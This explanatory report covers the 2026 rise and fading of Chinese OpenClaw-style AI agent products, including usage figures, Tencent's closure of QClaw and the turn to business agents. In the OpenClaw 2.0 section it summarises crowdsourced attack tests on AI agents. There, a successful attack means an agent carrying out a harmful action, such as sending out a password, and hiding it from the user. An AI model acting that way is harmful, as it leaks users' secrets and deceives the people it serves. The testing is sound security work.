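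The pre-release risk assessment Gao proposes might have revealed weaknesses like those Wang, Gao and colleagues found, and it would create a record of what the firm knew. But it wouldn't determine who pays for the lost correspondence.

The official documents from March don't determine this either, because they advise people how to avoid harm. A law might, but in 2026 the State Council's work plan still only called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Until there is a law, much would depend on showing what the agent did and why. The NVDB tells users to keep detailed logs, but a hosted version's logs are on the servers of the company the customer might want to sue.

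## Who used the products, and what became of them?

People were still queuing for OpenClaw when the first official warnings came out. On 11 March, the day the industry ministry's database published its six dos and six don'ts, visitors lined up at Baidu's headquarters in Beijing to have engineers install the software on their laptops. Interest began to fade within weeks. By the autumn the large firms were concentrating on agents for offices, and Tencent was preparing to close QClaw, its best-known copy of OpenClaw.

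### Who wanted an agent in March?

Gordon reported that nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on 6 March. CNBC's *Lobster buffet* (2026) reports only that Tencent helped "hundreds" of people install OpenClaw, so some of those who queued may have gone home without it. It is unknown how many were still using it a week later.

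Tencent's own agent, WorkBuddy, was also popular. It opened to the public on 9 March, and the next day Tencent apologised for failed logins and increased its server capacity tenfold, according to DoNews' news page *WorkBuddy*.

Other people paid someone to install OpenClaw for them. City News Service describes a user in Beijing who paid 499 yuan ($72) for a home visit, a month of tokens, and connections to Feishu and GitHub. The installer, who had worked in internet operations and had no technical background, started after seeing similar offers online. He was getting several orders a day, mostly from people in film, media, finance and technology.

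Some large companies also sold installation help. From 10 March, JD customers could pay 399 yuan for remote installation by a maintenance team from the computer maker Lenovo, according to CNBC. Cheng had found small sellers charging 50 to 300 yuan for remote help. Meituan reportedly announced a similar partnership with Lenovo a day before JD's service began. This may be why Zhang's list of thirteen firms includes Meituan, which had no identifiable OpenClaw version of its own.

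Most reports of how people used their agents are anecdotal. CFR mentions product management, automatic replies for takeaway businesses and livestream translation. Enthusiasts on social media claimed that an agent could mark students' work or trade shares around the clock, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

### How many people used the products?

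By 12 March, China had overtaken the United States in OpenClaw use, according to SecurityScorecard figures cited by CNBC. SecurityScorecard's data that month showed nearly twice as many deployments in China as in the United States.

A deployment is an installed copy, and one person can have several. CNBC doesn't explain how SecurityScorecard made the comparison. If it scanned the internet, as it did for its February count of exposed copies, it would have found rented servers more easily than laptops on home networks. That could exaggerate China's lead, because Chinese cloud companies had promoted rented servers since January. But a scan would miss WorkBuddy, which isn't a copy of OpenClaw, and probably most copies of AutoClaw, whose installer keeps the gateway off the public internet.

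#### QClaw's first week

Chinese articles often credit QClaw with several million users in its first week of testing, but none of them attributes the figure to Tencent. Leiphone's *独家丨腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw团队* ("Exclusive: Tencent merges the WorkBuddy and QClaw teams") cites only "media reports". Yang Liang (2026), in DoNews' *消息称腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw团队* ("Tencent said to merge the WorkBuddy and QClaw teams"), repeats Leiphone's sentence, but the page's summary gives over one million. The lower figure is probably a loose summary of the higher one, not a separate estimate.

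QClaw may have had from one million to several million users after a week, though "users" may only mean people who signed up. A September opinion column on DoNews refers to several million registrations and cites an estimate of 2.259 million monthly active users from the market research firm QuestMobile. The column doesn't give the month for that estimate.

#### WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy's figures are better documented, but they count visits, not users. The research firm Analysys recorded 20.97 million visits to WorkBuddy on personal computers in June, compared with 12.79 million to ByteDance's programming tool TRAE and 7.88 million to Alibaba's office agent QoderWork, according to TMTPost's *QClaw停运、用户被迁往WorkBuddy* ("QClaw closes and its users move to WorkBuddy").

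WorkBuddy had 20.97 million visits in June. The DoNews column reports this as 20 million monthly users, which is almost certainly wrong. If a typical user opened WorkBuddy 20 times that month, the visits would come from about one million people.

Tencent claims that WorkBuddy has more daily users than any other agent of its kind in China, according to IT168's *腾讯云首发效率智能体工具集，构建面向多元人群的AI生产力入口* (2026) ("Tencent Cloud launches a set of efficiency agents ..."), but the article doesn't give the number.

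### Why did people give up?

Some people wanted to remove the software almost at once. On 11 March, five days after the queue in Shenzhen, City News Service ran a headline about "doorstep uninstallation services". According to KrASIA, sellers who had advertised installation for 299 yuan on the social network Xiaohongshu and the second-hand marketplace Xianyu soon offered removal at the same price.

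These advertisements are evidence that sellers expected customers, but nobody seems to have counted the removals. Demand was plausible, because people who couldn't install OpenClaw from a terminal might not have known how to remove it either, and the official warnings had just given them a reason to try.

Cost was a common complaint. In a post translated by Global Voices, the technology blogger Yuan Guoxing put the price of a Mac Mini, Apple's small desktop computer, at 4,300 yuan, and the alternative, a rented server, at 50 to 200 yuan a month. A cheap Chinese model added 30 to 80 yuan a month for light use, and serious work could cost tens or hundreds of yuan a day.

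Mistakes could make the bill much higher. According to an opinion column on TMTPost, a programmer's badly configured agent called the model in a loop overnight and ran up 12,000 yuan in three days. The column doesn't name the programmer or a source, but the story is believable because an agent can keep making paid calls while its owner is asleep.

People also found the agents unreliable. *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* ("QClaw's closure ends the nationwide lobster craze"), a September commentary by Chaojiaodu (2026), reports that tasks often failed when the layout of a web page or document changed. Users then had to adjust the skill, which could take longer than doing the job by hand.

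A one-click installer doesn't solve these problems. It also doesn't help people who have no suitable task for an agent, a point the technology site ifanr makes in *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) ("OpenClaw's biggest update ever is here ..."). A chatbot is useful as soon as someone has a question, but an agent's owner has to think of a job worth automating, set the agent's permissions and repair it when something breaks.

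### Anthropic's change in April

OpenClaw became more expensive for many Claude users on 4 April, when Anthropic stopped covering its use under Claude subscriptions. According to DoNews, Anthropic said it had not designed the subscriptions for such third-party tools. Subscribers could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they bought extra usage at a 30% discount or paid by the token through the API.

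Subscribers paid a fixed fee, so those who left agents running all day could use far more than they paid for.

Steinberger later blamed himself for tuning OpenClaw so closely to Anthropic's models, according to Zimubang's article of 1 September 2026, *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里* ("The father of the lobster, trapped in the lobster"). Zimubang counts the change among the main causes of OpenClaw's decline.

Anthropic's decision was probably a smaller cause of the decline in China, where Claude isn't officially available. Downloads of OpenClaw had also peaked in mid-March, about three weeks before the change, so the decision may have sped up the decline abroad but didn't start it.

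### How far did interest fall?

Zimubang collected these figures for the original OpenClaw:

| Measure | At or near the peak | Late August |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits, apparently per month | 28.8 million | Under 10 million |
| Weekly downloads from npm | Over 1.5 million in mid-March | Back to the level before the craze |
| New GitHub stars | 5,900 a day in February and March | About 800 a week |

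Visits had already fallen to 14.2 million in April. Zimubang first describes them as visits to OpenClaw's GitHub page and later only as visits to OpenClaw, so it's unclear which site the figures cover.

The download figures overstate the loss of users. Existing users download the package again whenever they update, and OpenClaw's developers had released 106 stable versions in 230 days, about one every two days. They then released none for almost seven weeks before 31 August, so downloads would have dropped in those weeks even if nobody had left.

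The early figure of 5,900 new stars a day is too high, because two months at that rate would have added about 348,000. OpenClaw had 117,532 stars at the end of January and, according to ifanr, a little over 388,000 at the end of August, a gain of only about 271,000 in seven months. Counts from Ecosyste.ms suggest about 4,200 a day in February. The later rate of 800 a week is still about 97% lower than that. Part of the drop is natural, because a programmer can star a project only once.

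All three measures fell sharply, so interest in OpenClaw clearly declined, although it's hard to tell how many active users it lost. The figures are also a poor measure of how much people used the Chinese products, because someone who uses Kimi Claw in a browser doesn't download OpenClaw from npm or need to visit its GitHub page.

The main evidence for China is the WeChat Index, which measures interest in a term on WeChat. According to Chaojiaodu, interest in "lobster" peaked in March and has fallen since. The TMTPost column reports that monthly visits to QClaw fell by 99.19% in April, but gives no source. QClaw is a desktop program, and people who controlled it from WeChat had little reason to return to its website after downloading it. The drop may reflect a collapse in new interest, but it doesn't establish that 99% of users stopped using QClaw.

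### The turn to business customers

An individual might pay a few dozen yuan a month for an agent and use tokens worth more than that. Companies are more attractive customers because they can buy accounts for many employees and will pay for control over what the agents do. OpenClaw itself was a poor fit for companies. In March, DingTalk sent the press a statement whose headline advised companies not to install it, according to KrASIA. ByteDance told its own staff not to use OpenClaw in core production systems and recommended an internal tool called ByteClaw, according to DoNews.

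Such problems gave the firms something to sell:

- **DuMate**, which Baidu released on 22 March, is a version of OpenClaw that companies install on their own machines. It has a sandbox, asks for approval before certain operations and works with office software.
- **ClawPro**, from Tencent Cloud, followed on 2 April. Tencent advertised that a company could set it up in ten minutes for about 100 yuan. Administrators can control token use at three levels.
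- **Wukong**, which DingTalk developed, connects several agents for business tasks such as research and editing. DingTalk's advice against OpenClaw was reasonable on security grounds, but it also had a competing product.
- **MuleRun** began as an internal start-up at Alibaba Cloud.

The reports don't describe Wukong or MuleRun as copies of OpenClaw, so these two products belong more to the turn towards business than to the original wave.

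Tencent added an enterprise edition of WorkBuddy on 5 June. According to IT168's *腾讯云发布WorkBuddy企业版与办公智能体套件，开创效率办公新范式* (2026) ("Tencent Cloud releases WorkBuddy enterprise edition ..."), employees and agents can work on the same project, and some agents run in the cloud around the clock. Managers can see how much each member uses, set permissions and choose whether to run the software on Tencent's servers or their own. These features are ordinary in office software, but OpenClaw, which began as a personal assistant, had few of them in March.

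*AI work agents* (Cao, 2026) reported that by July, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group were showing agents for companies at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Ant's platform came with 200 templates for "digital experts".

The firms then began to combine products that did similar work. *WorkBuddy 跑出来后，钉钉飞书放下了“入口”执念* ("After WorkBuddy's success, DingTalk and Feishu drop their obsession with the entry point"; Xinlichang, 2026) reports that Alibaba merged Wukong, MuleRun and QoderWork in July under DingTalk's new chief executive, Chen Yusen. The new product, Qianwen Office, is based mainly on QoderWork and entered public testing on 3 August. Alibaba promised that existing customers would keep what they had paid for.

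ByteDance merged Feishu's product team with Doubao's on 30 July and released an office agent, Doubao Work, on 25 August. Baidu added its internal office agent to DuMate in August. In September it also added its programming assistant, which more than ten million developers had used.

### How Tencent closed QClaw

On 5 June Tencent was still improving QClaw, with links to Tencent Docs, its meeting software and QQ Mail. Less than four months later it announced the closure:

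- On 29 June, Shuyu Zhang, the product manager who had proposed QClaw, left Tencent.
- On 18 July, Tencent released a WorkBuddy phone app, which could start tasks on the user's computer from a distance, according to ITHome's *腾讯整合Workbuddy与QClaw两款AI产品团队* (2026) ("Tencent merges the teams of two AI products, WorkBuddy and QClaw"). Remote control had been QClaw's main attraction.
- On 20 July, Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into Cloud Product Department 6, which ran WorkBuddy. Leiphone, which broke the story, reported that QClaw would continue to operate.
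- On 24 September, the QClaw team announced that the service would close at 00:00 on 24 December 2026.

Tencent stopped new registrations, subscription sales and renewals on the day of the notice. Cailian Press reported in *腾讯QClaw，将于12月24日停止运营* (2026) ("Tencent's QClaw to stop operating on 24 December") that Tencent cancelled automatic renewals on subscribers' behalf. Existing users can continue until the closure. Yicai reported that those who want to leave earlier can apply for a refund of the unused part of their subscription.

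Tencent wants these users to move to WorkBuddy. A migration tool transfers their settings, the agent's memory and personality, and past conversations. Users who complete the move receive 1,000 WorkBuddy points, and people who have never paid for WorkBuddy can get up to 5,000 more with their first membership. According to TechNode's *Tencent’s QClaw to stop operating on December 24* (2026), backups remain available until 24 March 2027. Tencent will then delete users' data, except what the law requires it to keep.

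WorkBuddy can follow OpenClaw skills, which should make the move easier, though some skills may behave differently there. TMTPost doubts that QClaw's simple way of controlling a home computer through WeChat will survive unchanged. WorkBuddy already offers control from WeChat and a phone app, so users will probably keep the function but may find it less convenient.

People who would rather stay with OpenClaw can install the original, which QClaw's closure doesn't affect. It's unclear whether OpenClaw can read a QClaw backup.

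#### Was there an internal contest?

Tencent's explanation is brief. A representative told Yicai that the company was adjusting its business and combining resources to offer a better agent service.

Many Chinese commentators see the closure as the end of a "horse race", in which a company lets several teams build similar products and keeps the winner. Tencent has a reputation for this, and WeChat came out of a contest between three teams, according to the DoNews column. Chaojiaodu says the competitors this time were QClaw, WorkBuddy and Marvis, an assistant from the team behind Tencent's app store. In its account, WorkBuddy won because companies would pay for it, while most of QClaw's users tried it for free and then stopped using it.

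On 2 July, three days after leaving Tencent, Shuyu Zhang denied that QClaw and WorkBuddy were competing, according to Yicai. She wrote that they had "the same boss", that the same people had at times worked on attracting users to both, and that each product had its own purpose.

Her account deserves some weight because she worked on QClaw from the start. But two products under the same boss can still compete, since the boss can compare them and keep the stronger one. Chaojiaodu's version also has a weakness, because it says all three products were built on OpenClaw, and Tencent denies this for WorkBuddy.

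Tencent ended up with two desktop agents that did similar jobs, QClaw and WorkBuddy, though it may not have planned for them to compete. When it combined the teams, WorkBuddy had the stronger position with business customers, and keeping both products would have meant paying twice for much of the same work. The DoNews column goes further and claims that Tencent used QClaw to test whether a free consumer agent could cover its costs. Nothing Tencent has published supports that claim, and Zhang's early enthusiasm for OpenClaw is a better explanation of QClaw's origin.

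### OpenClaw 2.0

Meanwhile, OpenClaw's developers tried to fix the problems that had given the Chinese firms an opportunity. On 31 August, Beijing time, they released version 2026.8.1, which they call OpenClaw 2.0. It had 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and included more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed changes to the code), about half of all those the project had ever accepted.

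Installation is much simpler. The software looks for an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a model on the user's computer, and sets up what it can by itself. The reviews don't explain how the Claude option fits with Anthropic's April decision. After setup, users start in a redesigned browser page, where they can follow the agent's progress. A task can also move from a laptop to a rented machine and continue there.

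Several changes deal with security. When the agent needs a password, the user enters it in a masked field, which keeps it out of the chat record and hidden from the model. OpenClaw also blocks any setup that would expose the gateway to the internet without a login. The project published results from 272,000 crowdsourced attacks on AI agents in 41 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model tested. Zimubang, which reports these figures, doesn't say whether the agents ran on OpenClaw, so the tests may not measure its new safeguards.

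Those rates look far better than the ones Shan and colleagues measured in the spring, but they use a narrower definition of a successful attack. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and also hid it from the user. If the agent sent out a password and told the user, the attack would count as a failure.

Reviewers disagreed about how much the new version matters. ifanr considers it a real step from a tool for enthusiasts towards a product for ordinary people. It also warns that existing users will have a lot of work to do, because the developers removed one built-in plugin, changed how some models connect and planned to start retiring more plugin functions in September. Companies that maintain plugins, such as Tencent, would have to adapt again.

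Zimubang is harsher, asking why OpenClaw took so long when most rival agents already installed with a double click and had comparable memory features. That criticism is fair about the installer, since AutoClaw had offered much the same in March, but less fair about the shared workspaces and movable tasks, which most of the March products did not advertise. Both reviews rely largely on the project's own description, so they are a poor guide to how well OpenClaw 2.0 does everyday jobs.

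### Where the products stand in December 2026

The table gives the status, as of 5 December 2026, of the March products and the business products that followed. "Unknown" means that the latest clear evidence dates from the spring, not that the product has closed.

| Product | Firm | Status | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | Closing on 24 December; open to existing users | Notice of 24 September |
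| WorkBuddy | Tencent | Running | TMTPost, 16 November |
| ClawPro | Tencent | Probably running | Upgrade on 5 June, IT168 |
| Kimi Claw | Moonshot AI | Probably running | Zimubang, 1 September |
| ArkClaw | ByteDance | Probably running, with an enterprise edition | Zimubang, 1 September |
| DuMate | Baidu | Running in September; absorbed two other Baidu products | TMTPost, 24 September |
| DuClaw | Baidu | Unknown | Launch in March |
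| CoPaw | Alibaba | Renamed QwenPaw | AgentScope, undated |
| Wukong and MuleRun | Alibaba | Merged into Qianwen Office | Xinlichang, 6 August |
| JVS Claw | Alibaba | Unknown | Public launch in March |
| HiClaw | Alibaba | Unknown | Release in April |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | Unknown | Security tests in April |
| AutoGLM-OpenClaw | Zhipu AI | Unknown | TechNode, March |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | Unknown | Security tests in April |
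| LobsterAI | NetEase Youdao | Unknown | Launch report in March |
| NamiClaw | 360 | Unknown | Reports from the spring |
| OpenClaw cloud service | JD.com | Unknown | JD's account of 24 March |
| miclaw | Xiaomi | Unknown | Closed test in March |
| Xiaoyi Claw | Huawei | Unknown | Closed test in March |
| Lobster Universe | Honor | Unknown | Announcement in March |

Among the products marked as running, WorkBuddy has the strongest evidence. In mid-November, TMTPost's *豆包和WorkBuddy，决战“上班时间”* ("Doubao and WorkBuddy fight over working hours") described it as competing with ByteDance's Doubao for office users. The evidence for Kimi Claw and ArkClaw is weaker, because Zimubang mentions both in the present tense but doesn't report trying them.
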